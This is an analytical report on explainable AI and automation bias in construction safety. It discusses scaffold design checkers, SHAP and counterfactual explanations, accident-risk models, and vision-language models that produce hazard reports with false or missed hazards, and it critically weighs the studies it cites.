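Managers might learn to correct for a biased indicator themselves. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), people have to compare the stated confidence with the outcome over many cases and gradually adjust how they read it. The manager of a renovation may wait months to learn whether a cost forecast was right, and by then the tool may have changed. Forecasts of delivery dates can be checked sooner.

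A firm can do this comparison for its managers by recording each forecast, the indicator shown with it and the eventual result. If 90% of deliveries marked green arrive on time but only 50% of those marked red do, managers have good reason to check the red ones first. If the figures are 75% and 70%, the colours are nearly useless, even if managers like them. Čustović and colleagues suggest a way for managers to log their doubts about a digital twin's assessments. By adding those entries to the record, the firm could also see how often the managers were right to doubt the twin.

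## Explanations for engineers: scaffold design checks and accident-risk scores

To redo a doubtful scaffold check, an engineer needs to know what the software calculated and from which data. Explanations are meant to provide this information, but some formats give the engineer much more to check than others.

### Four ways to explain a scaffold check

Suppose software checks the design of a 20-metre-high scaffold. Under a rule invented for this example, the ties holding the scaffold to the building may be at most 4 metres apart vertically, but the drawing shows 6 metres between the third and fourth rows of ties.

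| Format | What the engineer might read | What the engineer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | "Fail. Maximum tie spacing is 4 metres. Rows 3 and 4 are 6 metres apart." | Whether the rule fits this scaffold and the measurement is right |
| Feature attribution | "Risk 72 out of 100. Average 40, tie spacing +20, height +15, firm ground −3." | Whether the inputs are right |
| Similar past case | "Closest match: an 18-metre scaffold with widely spaced ties that came off the wall in a storm." | Whether the two scaffolds are alike in ways that matter |
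| Smallest change that would alter the result | "Would pass with one more row of ties between rows 3 and 4." | Whether the changed design is safe by the engineer's own calculation |

The last format, called a counterfactual explanation, can save an engineer work, but the smallest change that turns a fail into a pass often produces a design that only just passes. If the software's limit is slightly too lenient, that design may be unsafe.

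The available explanation formats depend on the software. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review for the construction industry, Love, Fang and colleagues (2022) distinguish models that people can follow from models that need a separate explanation afterwards. An engineer can work through a small set of rules by hand, but this becomes impractical with hundreds of interacting rules. Neural networks are too complex to follow, so a second program usually has to generate the explanation, which can be wrong about how the network produced its result.

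One such program, LIME, slightly alters the inputs for a single case, records how the complex model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Love, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that LIME can miss important inputs and that its explanations can vary from run to run. They also give a formal condition for calling a simple model *g* similar to a complex model *f*. The average distance between their outputs must be no more than a small number ε:

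E[*d*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*))] ≤ ε

An average can hide a serious mismatch. If the two models agree exactly on 99 designs and differ by 50 points on the hundredth, which may be the unsafe one, the average difference is only half a point.

### The scaffold checker experiment

*Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States* reports an experiment on how people respond to a tool that assesses the safety of scaffold designs. Researchers assigned participants to four groups, one for each combination of low or high automation and low or high transparency. They measured trust, mental workload and situation awareness with questionnaires and electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Participants also rated how explainable, satisfying and usable the tool was.

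People who used the highly transparent versions trusted the tool significantly more and rated it higher. The level of automation had no significant effect on any of these measures, though a comparison between separate groups can easily miss a modest effect. The benefits of transparency tended to be clearer when automation was low.

The researchers note that designers might have expected the opposite, since highly automated systems seem more complex and so seem to need more explanation. The result may be due to people having more use for the tool's reasoning when they do more of the assessment themselves. The researchers conclude that every tool for checking design safety should explain its logic, especially if it automates little.

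The measures cannot support that conclusion. An engineer may find a tool clear, satisfying and trustworthy and still approve an unsafe scaffold that it has passed, and none of the measures shows how many of the tool's wrong assessments people caught.

### What reasons and confidence values do to wrong advice

Researchers in other fields have tested whether such information helps people catch wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident.

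Students accepted more of the program's correct recommendations when they could see its reasoning. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. But they did not reject more of the wrong recommendations, even though the mistakes were visible on the screen. For example, if the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. The students' reliance on the program therefore became more accurate overall, but for a scaffold checker, catching more errors would have been the more important improvement.

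Showing students confidence values brought no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and found the work harder. Seeing the reasoning did not help them tell which of the lower-confidence recommendations were wrong.

The effect of confidence values may depend on how unreliable the low-confidence advice is. The paper contrasts its result with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which confidence information reduced overreliance. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. The low-confidence advice given to the students was right 60% of the time, so always rejecting it would not have worked well for them.

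*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result that is more worrying for safety. Some participants saw only an AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and a separate recommendation for each type of data the AI had used. The AI was again right 75% of the time.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
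| Separate recommendations and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The richer display improved the overall score because most of the advice was right, but people caught fewer of its errors. In 100 decisions, they would reject about seven fewer right recommendations and follow about two more wrong ones. The richer display does less harm only if following wrong advice is less than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting right advice. Wrongly approving a scaffold design could kill someone, which is much worse than the day of rechecking that a wrong rejection may require, so showing the plain recommendation might be safer.

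*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that many studies found automation bias but others found little or none. The studies also disagree on whether experts in a field show this bias, so engineers can't assume their expertise will protect them. Some studies found that counterfactual explanations led people to consider a recommendation for longer, while others found that they only added mental effort.

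### How feature attribution works

Accident-risk scores often come from models with many inputs and no single rule to quote, so feature attribution is a common way to explain them. Its basic formula is a sum:

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction for one case, φ₀ is the model's average prediction, and each other term is the contribution of one input. Positive contributions raise the prediction from the average, and negative ones lower it.

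Take an invented model that predicts the chance of an accident on a scaffold in the coming month.

| Part of the prediction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 6.0 |
| Crew is working overtime | +3.5 |
| Crew is new to the site | +2.5 |
| Inspections take place twice a week | +3.0 |
| Scaffold is low | −1.0 |
| Prediction for this scaffold | 14.0 |

The calculation is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the inspections and the height always add the same amounts, but overtime is worse for a new crew. Overtime alone would add 2 points and a new crew alone would add 1, but the two together add 6. The method known as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the 6 points by considering the inputs in every possible order:

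- If overtime comes first, it adds 2 points and the new crew adds the other 4.
- If the new crew comes first, it adds 1 point and overtime adds the other 5.

SHAP then averages the results, giving overtime (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points and the new crew (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5. The contributions always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. An engineer can check this sum, but it would be correct even if the model were badly wrong about scaffolds.

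The contributions may also hide the interaction between overtime and the new crew. An engineer who reads "+3.5" for overtime might expect a ban on overtime to lower the prediction by 3.5 points. In this model, the ban would lower it by 5 points, from 14% to 9%, because the new crew alone adds only 1 point.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

The oddest line in the table is the 3 points for frequent inspections, which should make a scaffold safer. A model can learn such a link if site managers inspect dangerous scaffolds more often. These invented records show how:

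| Type of scaffold | Inspected weekly | Had an accident | Inspected twice a week | Had an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Complex | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) |

Within each type of scaffold, the accident rate is half as high with twice-weekly inspections. Across all the records it is more than twice as high, because most of the scaffolds inspected twice a week are complex. A model given the inspection schedule but not the complexity would predict 9.1% for a scaffold inspected twice a week, and would attribute the 2.65 points above the 6.45% average to the inspections.

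That attribution describes the model correctly, but following it as advice would be dangerous. A manager who went back to weekly inspections would lower the predicted risk but, if the inspections cause the difference, double the actual risk. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness, because the smallest change that lowers this model's score might be to inspect less.

If the model also included each scaffold's complexity as an input, the contribution of frequent inspections would become negative. The 2022 review by Love and colleagues gives a similar example from research on collusion in construction tenders. The number of bidders can appear to make collusion more or less likely, depending on which other inputs the model includes.

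Love and colleagues cite a case from medicine in which models seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays but relied on features unrelated to the disease. The models failed when researchers tried them in new hospitals.

It is easy to mistake a predictor for a cause. To show how explanations could help managers, Love and colleagues describe a hypothetical project with an 87% predicted risk of delay. Twelve days of bad-weather delay contribute the most to that figure, 25 percentage points. Their counterfactual explanation is that the predicted risk would fall to 48% with six days of weather delay instead of 12 and two design changes a month instead of four. A manager can't change the weather, though covering the work might reduce the days lost. And if design changes are frequent because the client is confused, refusing half of them may lower the predicted risk without making the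 project any faster.

### What accident records leave out

A model also can't attribute risk to something that nobody recorded. Koch, Shayboun and Kifokeris (2024), in *AI risks*, studied this problem at a large contractor in Sweden while developing an AI system to help prevent accidents. The system was to learn from the company's accident database, where safety engineers, middle managers and health and safety representatives register accidents. The company already used the data for a yearly analysis of major accidents.

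The researchers examined the data and interviewed 12 employees, including four safety engineers and four safety representatives. The data were hard to understand without the safety managers' help and took a long time to clean. Even after years of reporting, the accident descriptions were not detailed enough. Interviewees mostly attributed accidents to human error and workers' behaviour, and rarely to factors such as time pressure.

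A worker might skip a harness check because the crew is two days behind schedule, and then fall. If the accident report lists only "failed to check harness", a model trained on it can link the fall to the worker's carelessness but not to the schedule. A chart of how much each factor contributed to the risk score would then present the reporters' assumptions as a finding from data. An engineer might respond by adding harness training without changing the deadline.

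Koch and colleagues argue that explaining such a system starts with understanding who produced the data and what they tend to believe about accidents. They also warn that designing the system around its users' priorities doesn't guarantee that it will work, because users may share the assumptions of the people who produced the data. The company had not put any AI system into use, so the study can't show how the company's engineers would respond to a risk score. But the findings do suggest that it would be useful for the screen to list likely causes that the reports seldom mention.

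### A fall-risk dashboard in Norway

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology instead trained a model on experts' judgements of risk. *A Prototype Risk Assessment Dashboard for the Construction Industry* (Nishat, Rauzy and Olsson, 2025) describes a program for estimating the risk of falls from roofs, scaffolds, ladders and machinery.

The user describes a situation with 20 sliders, which cover planning, hazards, influences such as training, and safety barriers. The sliders show words such as "poor" or "good" alongside the numbers. A neural network then estimates how likely and how severe an accident would be. The dashboard shows each estimate as a bar with its risk level beside it: low up to 0.25, medium up to 0.50, high up to 0.75, and critical above that.

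Users can move a slider on the dashboard and watch the result change, so it doesn't need separate software to produce counterfactual explanations. Moving the slider shows how the model responds to each input, but not whether the same change would make a real site safer. Users can also agree or disagree with an estimate and enter their own values, which the program saves for retraining.

#### Agreement with experts

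The researchers trained the network on 1,000 random simulated situations, then retrained it with experts' corrections. They compared its risk scores with the experts' in 20 test scenarios, five for each type of fall, before and after a round of retraining.

The most serious mismatch involved a scaffold with a high hazard and little protection. The experts rated its risk at 0.48, but the model gave it 0.20, which counts as low on the dashboard's scale. After retraining, the model's estimate rose to 0.37, which counts as medium, as the experts' rating does, but is still well below that rating. In general, the model did best in well-planned, low-risk situations and tended to underestimate the risk in dangerous ones.

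Retraining reduced the average gap between the model's scores and the experts' by 28% (machinery) to 56% (ladders). The paper concludes that retraining "can reduce workplace hazards", but these figures show only that the model's scores moved closer to the experts'.

In a later comparison of 300 pairs of ratings, the model's and experts' scores differed by an average of 0.11, almost half the width of a risk category. The correlation was 0.57, so the model's scores accounted for about a third of the variation in the experts' scores. The model's estimate was too high in 59% of cases, which Nishat and colleagues consider a reasonable bias for a safety tool. But a model that slightly overrates many safe situations can still badly underrate a dangerous one, as happened in the scaffold case.

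Agreement with experts is also an uncertain measure of quality here. The dashboard is designed to show experts the model's estimate before they respond, so some may adjust their rating towards it. The two would then agree more often even if the model had learned nothing. Asking experts for their rating first would avoid this.

The sliders may also cause the "customisation bias" that Ziadeh and Knoche describe, in which people trust a system too much because they believe its output reflects their own input. Someone who has just set 20 sliders could easily feel that the resulting score is their own assessment.

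Ten experts from four leading Norwegian construction companies saw the dashboard at a workshop, and the researchers report strong interest. The researchers have not yet tested it widely on real sites. So far they have tested only how closely the model matches a few experts on invented scenarios, not whether it improves engineers' decisions or prevents falls.

### Should explanations come with evidence?

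Love and colleagues argue that explanations are of little use without evidence that they are true. A chart can show how a model reached its result, but engineers also need reasons to believe that result. Love and colleagues say researchers need both a correlation and a mechanism that explains it to establish that one thing causes another.

This test works well for the scaffold examples. If collapses are more common where ties are far apart, that is a correlation, and a structural calculation showing that each tie carries more wind load provides the mechanism. Frequent inspections also correlate with accidents in the invented records, but an inspection can't plausibly make a scaffold fall. An engineer who applied the test would look for another cause and might find it in the scaffolds' complexity.

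Love and colleagues sort explanations into four tiers. A recommendation based on 12 controlled field trials would be in the top tier. The second tier is for explanations based on simulations or experts' rules of thumb, and the third is for those based on patterns in past data. The fourth is for suggestions with no visible reasoning, which they consider suitable only for unimportant tasks. Most feature attributions would be in the third tier, even if their numbers look precise.

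They also rank types of data, with live sensor readings first, historical records second, expert judgement third, and contracts and building codes fourth. This ranking is less convincing for scaffolds. A sensor can show that a scaffold is swaying but not why, and the Swedish study shows how sparse historical records can be. Building codes are ranked last, but their rules may be based on decades of engineering knowledge.

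The framework is theoretical. Love and colleagues acknowledge that it is abstract, may be hard to put into practice, and assumes that users have the time and ability to question an AI system.

#### The case for short explanations

The main objection is time, because an engineer with 30 scaffold drawings to approve by the afternoon won't read a summary of field trials for each. Love and colleagues themselves note that deadlines leave construction professionals little capacity for complex reasoning. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who get too much information tend either to follow the AI without thinking or to stop using it. They also report that experts depend less on explanations of individual results, because they can often decide from the raw data.

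More information doesn't always slow people down. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, students decided faster when they could see the program's reasoning, probably because the display had already done some of the calculations for them. This reduces workload, but it may also explain why the students missed the program's errors. An engineer who uses a tool's calculations without repeating them also adopts any mistakes in them.

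The two positions are compatible if different people do the work at different times. Before the tool goes into use, the supplier can gather the evidence for a rule or a risk factor, and an independent engineer can review it. The engineer with 30 drawings then needs only a short reason and a quick way to check it. For example, the tool could show "Ties 6 metres apart, limit 4 metres" and highlight the two rows on the drawing, which the engineer can check in a few seconds. If a result looks wrong, as a few will, the engineer can follow a link to the evidence.

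Highlighting the drawing also encourages engineers to judge for themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes two main ways to reduce overreliance. Designers can encourage users to consider the evidence, or they can help users understand the system through explanations and statements of certainty. The first seems more promising for scaffold checks, since engineers know more about scaffolds than about neural networks.

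### Would engineers catch a wrong answer?

*The Human Factor in Construction 4.0* (Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) asked 33 US construction professionals what they would do when a digital tool and human judgement disagreed. Most had more than 15 years of experience.

| Scenario | Would verify | Would accept the digital output |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 73% | 3% |
| Safety planning | 65% | 35% |
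| Cost estimate | 68% | 32% |

Most of the remaining respondents in the scheduling scenario chose a partial change or a discussion. The paper says that only 3% accepted automated outputs without review, but that figure applies only to scheduling. In the safety scenario, where a mistake could be most harmful, about a third would have accepted the output.

Farooqui and colleagues also report that people with a stronger sense of accountability were more likely to verify safety information. The evidence is weak because this was the only significant result among 12 correlations, and the survey asked about technology's effects on early-career employees, not about respondents' own sense of responsibility.

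The scenarios also told respondents that there was a conflict. An engineer who receives a wrong "pass" from a scaffold checker has to notice the problem without that hint. People may also verify less on a busy day than they say they would in a questionnaire.

A better test would give engineers a set of scaffold designs and a checker that passes some unsafe ones. The engineers would record their own verdict before seeing the checker's result. Researchers would randomly assign them to see that result alone, with the rule applied, or with a feature attribution. The main measure would be the share of unsafe designs that each group approved. Engineers could review half of the designs under a tight time limit.

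The test should include two kinds of error. In one, the checker misreads the drawing and reports a tie spacing of 4 metres instead of 6. The engineer could spot this if the explanation states the measurement. In the other, the checker ignores the plastic sheeting around the scaffold, which catches the wind and increases the load on the ties. The rule, the measurement and the sum of the contributions could then all look correct, so the engineer would have to notice that the sheeting is missing from the explanation.

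## Hazard reports written by vision-language models

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. A site manager can upload a photograph and get a written hazard report within seconds. The model has to rely on what the photograph shows, whereas a scaffold checker can take measurements from a drawing. The report may read like an inspector's even if parts of it have no basis in the photograph.

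### From photograph to report

In *Exploring a Multimodal Conversational Agent for Construction Site Safety*, de Marco, Niederwieser and Siegele (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o follow a fixed series of steps: describe the scene, name and explain the hazards, score their likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, recommend measures, and compare the scene with Italian safety law. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can spread through the whole report.

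Suppose a photograph shows a worker standing 20 metres from an excavator, well beyond its reach. This invented report contains one original mistake:

| Step | What the report says | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | "One worker and one excavator." | Both are there |
| Relation | "The worker is inside the excavator's swing radius." | The worker is far outside it |
| Hazard | "The boom could strike the worker." | The boom can't reach that far |
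| Rule | "Nobody may enter the swing radius of a running machine." | Nobody has broken this rule |
| Remedy | "Move the worker away and put up a barrier." | The worker is already clear |

The hazard, the rule and the remedy all follow logically from the wrong distance. A hurried manager who confirms that the picture shows a worker and an excavator, and that the site has such a rule, might accept the report.

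A report can also name the right hazard for the wrong reason. In one of de Marco and colleagues' photographs, a missing guardrail near an existing building created a risk of falling. GPT-4o reported a fall hazard but attributed it to uneven ground where the worker might slip. A manager who acted on that explanation would level the ground without installing a guardrail.

### Why a distant excavator sets off a warning

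The excavator example resembles a weakness found in real models. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 355 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same scene, excavator and worker, with the worker near the excavator in one image and far from it in the other. Qwen called 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous.

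The models had not simply failed to see the distance. From their internal activity, Zhou could usually tell whether the worker was near or far. Both models also gave the near scene a higher hazard score than the far one in most pairs (79% for Qwen and 73% for InternVL). Zhou describes the score with a simple sum:

*S* = *b* + Δ*r* + ε

Here *r* is 0 if the worker is far away and 1 if the worker is near, *b* is the average score for a far scene, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and ε is random variation. The model answers "hazard" whenever *S* is above zero. If *b* is 2 and Δ is 1, for example, a far scene scores about 2 and a near one about 3, so the model ranks them correctly but calls both hazardous.

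Much of *b* came from the worker's presence in the picture, which affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen classified only 11% of the scenes as hazardous. The models seem to have learned that pictures of workers with excavators usually show danger.

Sharper cameras would therefore do little to fix this error. Zhou reduced it by making Qwen's decision depend on the model's internal signal for distance. Qwen then correctly cleared 58% of safe scenes, up from 36%, while detecting the same share of real hazards. It still gave false warnings in the other 42% of safe scenes. Larger models may behave differently.

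### GPT-4o's record and a harder test from 2026

Much of the published evidence concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. De Marco and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reports on 100 site photographs with the judgement of three certified safety managers. About 44% of its warnings were false (roughly 86 per run), and it missed about 28% of the real hazards (roughly 43 per run). An inspector who checked every warning would find the false ones but would have no prompt to look for the missed hazards.

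The results hardly changed over five runs because the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. The agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the answers are right.

GPT-4o underestimated danger in another test. *Improving Construction Site Safety with Large Language Models* (La Fata, Barone and Cammarata, 2026) compared its danger ratings for 102 images, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of four safety experts. GPT-4o missed 30% of the scenes that the experts considered hazardous. In one, workers without helmets or gloves stood in the operating area of a concrete pump. The experts' average rating was 0.69, while GPT-4o gave 0.3 and mentioned the workers' high-visibility vests and the site's fencing.

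The model agreed with the experts on whether a scene was hazardous in 69% of cases. But the experts considered about 90% of the scenes hazardous, so a program that labeled every scene hazardous would have scored about 90%.

GPT-4o may have raised so many false warnings in the first study and so few in the second partly because the questions took different forms. Asking for a list of hazards encourages the model to find some, while asking for an overall rating lets reassuring details offset dangerous ones. A firm that changes the wording of its prompt may therefore need to test the system again.

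*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented in August 2026, covers newer models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. It uses about 3,000 expert-labelled images, selected from more than 100,000 inspection records collected at over 50 construction sites in the second half of 2025. In 2,200 tasks, the model must choose the main hazard from four similar options. In another 1,114, it must describe the hazard or confirm that there is none.

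The best overall score was near 60 out of 100. Cui and colleagues chose images that had confused a smaller model, so the score doesn't mean that the model would miss 40% of the hazards on an ordinary site. GPT-4o graded the written descriptions. In a check of 60 of them, it agreed with human reviewers in 88% to 90% of cases on whether the model had correctly judged if a hazard was present. The benchmark predates the leading models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

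### Tying each hazard to evidence

Two other studies from 2026 tried to reduce invented hazards by making models base their claims on evidence. Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, built a system that works in stages:

1. It finds the five most similar pictures in a collection of 1,040 labelled site photographs.
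2. A vision-language model compares the new picture with a checklist. It may confirm a hazard only if it can see a human factor, an unsafe physical condition and a failure of safety controls.
3. For each confirmed hazard, the system retrieves three safety rules that may apply.
4. A language model writes the report.

The researchers tested nine versions on 260 other photographs, which contained 421 labelled hazards. All nine used GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The researchers counted a hazard as invented if the photograph contained none of the visible signs required for it.

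| Version | Real hazards found | Reported hazards that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| General question about hazards | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| Instruction to report only what is visible | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 72.4% | 27.8% |
| Second check of each claim against the picture | 70.6% | 18.5% |
| Safety rules retrieved first | 74.6% | 24.1% |
| Checklist | 86.1% | 8.1% |
| Similar photographs | 89.8% | 4.3% |
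| Similar photographs and checklist | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Full system, including rules and written report | 89.6% | 6.1% |

With the general question, the model reported roughly 340 invented hazards. The full system reported about 25 and found about 100 more real hazards. The improvement was similar with four other models. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the share of invented hazards fell from 44.9% to 4.8%. All five models came out before 2026.

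Rules alone were much less effective than similar photographs. Rules define what a site must do, but they can't show whether the guardrail in the picture is missing. Writing the report also reintroduced some invented hazards, even though the model had instructions not to add any. A firm that tests only the detection stage would miss these.

#### Where the evidence runs out

The test favoured the system because the new photographs came from the same three public sources as the labelled collection, though from different scenes, and the people who labelled them used the same list of visible signs as the system's checklist. On an unfamiliar site, the system may find fewer useful matches. When none of the five retrieved pictures showed the right type of hazard, the system invented 26.3% of the hazards it reported.

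The checklist can also cause the system to miss hazards. Because it requires a human factor, the system should not report an open edge if the photograph shows nobody near it, even though an inspector would want to know about the edge before workers return. The model doesn't always follow the checklist either. In one of the researchers' examples, it reported a risk of falling from a scaffold even though it found no unsafe worker behaviour, which should have blocked the report.

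The system found 93.5% of hazards in clear photographs but only 77.2% in blurred ones. Orooje and colleagues recommend marking poor photographs as unsuitable for automatic assessment, so that nobody takes a missing warning as a sign of safety.

#### Fewer false reports, more missed hazards

*Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (Adil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,833 photographs to test six vision-language models small enough to run on a site computer. A separate program first locates the workers and machines in each photograph, and the models then receive those locations along with the picture.

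With the best of them, Google's Gemma-3 4B, the share of reported hazards that were real rose from 24.5% to 60.1%. But the share of real hazards that it found fell from 57.0% to 43.7%. For every 100 real hazards, these rates imply the following:

| Version | Hazards found | Hazards missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 57 | 43 | 176 |
| Picture and object locations | 44 | 56 | 29 |

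The locations prevent about 147 false reports but lead to 13 more missed hazards, or about 11 fewer false reports for each extra miss. A combined score that weighs the two rates equally rose from 34.5% to 50.6%, but the version without locations does less harm if missing a hazard is more than 11 times as bad as checking a false report. The program locates only workers and machines, so it can't point the model to an open edge or a bare cable.

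The model's explanations became more similar to the reference explanations, which Adil and colleagues treat as a sign of better reasoning. However, GPT-4o drafted the reference labels and explanations before a trained annotator corrected them, so some of GPT-4o's habits may have remained. The measure also compares the wording of the explanations and does not directly test whether the model's explanation matches the picture.

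### ConstructAI on Chinese sites

ConstructAI has been in use on more than a dozen large construction projects in China since early 2024. In *ConstructAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that the system combines video from workers' helmets, fixed cameras and drones. Small models on site check for urgent dangers, such as climbing without a harness, while larger models in the cloud analyse the footage in more detail.

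The worker's phone or helmet display shows a short explanation, such as "Harness not fastened while climbing", and sometimes a training video of the correct procedure. The system also writes a report with the type of violation, the risk level, the regulation and the required correction, and assigns it to a manager. It then analyses new footage or photographs to confirm that someone has fixed the problem.

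The system's developers report these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded violations | 929 | 1,200 |
| Recorded as corrected | 21 (2.3%) | 910 (75.8%) |
| Average delay before correction | About 340 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Incidents per 1,000 worker-hours | 5.7 | 3.7 |

If the figures are right, hazards now last for minutes instead of hours, which would be a major benefit. But the paper describes no comparison sites without the system, so other changes on the projects could have contributed. It is also unclear where the "before" figures came from. The table attributes the 929 violations to traditional inspection, but according to the introduction, ConstructAI recorded 929 violations automatically.

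The correction rate may partly reflect better records. Zhang and colleagues link the earlier rate of 2.3% to poor traceability, so crews may have fixed many problems that nobody logged. ConstructAI now assesses whether a correction is complete, and the paper doesn't report how often those assessments are wrong.

Other figures are hard to interpret. At 5.7 incidents per 1,000 hours, someone who works 2,000 hours a year would have more than 11 incidents, so either the count includes very minor events or the unit is wrong. The paper reports a 45% fall in repeat violations but gives no earlier figure for them. It also claims that response time fell from six hours to under 10 seconds, but the second figure covers only the time from detection to alert.

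The paper doesn't report how many alerts were false, which matters for workers who get them while climbing. It also doesn't measure whether workers check an alert before acting on it.

### What is known about the readers

None of these studies measured whether inspectors catch invented hazards. Orooje and colleagues came closest by showing reports to a site safety manager and a safety coordinator, each with three years of experience. Both found the full system's reports easier to inspect than the basic model's. Orooje and colleagues call the exercise exploratory, and it didn't test whether the two could spot a mistake.

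The survey by Farooqui and colleagues covers digital tools in general. About a third of respondents would have accepted the digital output in the safety scenario. Respondents' average scores for early-career employees, on a five-point scale, were 3.35 for reliance on technology, 3.15 for situation awareness, 3.02 for critical thinking and 2.86 for accountability. Farooqui and colleagues interpret the accountability score as a sign that people feel less responsible for decisions when they use digital tools.

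But the paper contradicts itself about what a low score means. It says the researchers reversed the scores for positively worded statements, so that a higher number always meant more reliance on automation. All the accountability statements are marked as reversed, so a score of 2.86 would mean slightly more accountability than the midpoint, yet elsewhere the paper says that higher accountability scores are better. The same contradiction affects the reported link between accountability and verifying safety information. In any case, answers to the four accountability statements agreed poorly with each other.

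Safety specialists also worry that firms will mistake monitoring for protection. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI Is Transforming Construction Safety, but Implementation May Be the Biggest Risk* warns that reliance on automatic alerts can weaken supervision and draw attention away from planning and physical safeguards. For example, however often a camera reports a missing guardrail, the edge remains dangerous until someone installs one. La Fata and colleagues warn that overreliance on AI could make people less vigilant.

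These warnings are plausible, but they are opinions. The articles contain no observations of supervisors who patrolled less after their firm installed cameras.

Occupational Health & Safety suggests judging a system by how quickly people respond and whether exposure to danger falls, rather than by how many alerts it produces. By that standard, the most useful figure in the ConstructAI paper is the time it takes to correct a hazard, if someone other than the system confirms the correction.

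### Making reports easier to check

Designers could help inspectors in at least four ways. The evidence so far is mostly about models:

| Measure | What researchers have tested | Tested on inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the part of the image | How well the mark fits the object or action | No |
| Quote the rule | Whether the rule is relevant | Two professionals rated the rules, but nobody measured inspectors' decisions |
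| Say "not visible" | Whether withholding unsupported hazards reduces errors | No |
| Ask the inspector to judge first | Nothing specific to hazard reports | No, only proposed |

ConstructAI **marks the image** by outlining the hazard. It scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much of the right area an outline covers with how accurate its edges are. For that test, two other AI models wrote the descriptions of what to outline. Even perfect outlines might not reveal the mistake in the excavator example, because the worker and the machine are both there. A line between them labeled with the estimated distance would be more useful, because the inspector could see at once that the distance was wrong.

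Quoting a rule lets the inspector look it up, but can also make an invented hazard seem official. When safety professionals reviewed the rules retrieved by Orooje and colleagues' system, they rated 8.6% irrelevant. They counted partly relevant rules as acceptable, so the share that didn't fully apply may be higher. The report should therefore also state which visible condition breaks the rule.

When a report gives no warning about guardrails, the model may have detected a guardrail or been unable to determine whether there was one. The words "not visible" would distinguish the two cases. In one of de Marco and colleagues' low-quality photographs, GPT-4o couldn't make out a scaffold's guardrails and reported a fall hazard. "Guardrails not visible, take a closer photograph" would have been accurate and told the inspector what to do. Orooje and colleagues tested a system that withholds hazards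 it can't confirm, but when it confirms none, it returns "no confirmed hazard", which a reader could easily take to mean that the site is safe.

Asking a model to reason step by step is a poor substitute for this. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) cites research in which such reasoning made models overconfident, because their confidence reflected how well an answer agreed with their own reasoning instead of the evidence in the image.

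If the inspector judges a photograph before reading the model's report, the report can't influence that first judgement, and the inspector may notice hazards the model missed. Judging first wouldn't remove automation bias, since people in the aircraft-identification experiment also answered first and some still changed their answers to follow wrong advice. It would also take time, so a firm could ask for a first judgement on only one photograph in ten. That sample would show how often inspectors change their minds and whether they are right to do so.

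### When hazard cameras watch performance

Workers may also distrust these systems because a camera that can recognise a missing harness can also record who is resting. Occupational Health & Safety reports concerns about privacy, fairness and the use of data, and says that workers may resist a system they see mainly as a way to monitor them. It advises firms to make clear that the system is meant to prevent injuries, not track productivity, and to involve workers' representatives early. The article gives no survey figures for how common these concerns are.

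In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?*, Bui, Chodosh and Tavakoli (2026) asked GPT-4o about workers' actions and emotions in 1,000 still photographs, without training it for the task. Its answers about whether someone was taking a break matched the human labels in 88% of cases. The researchers want to help robots respond to people, but with little technical change an employer could ask the same question to count breaks.

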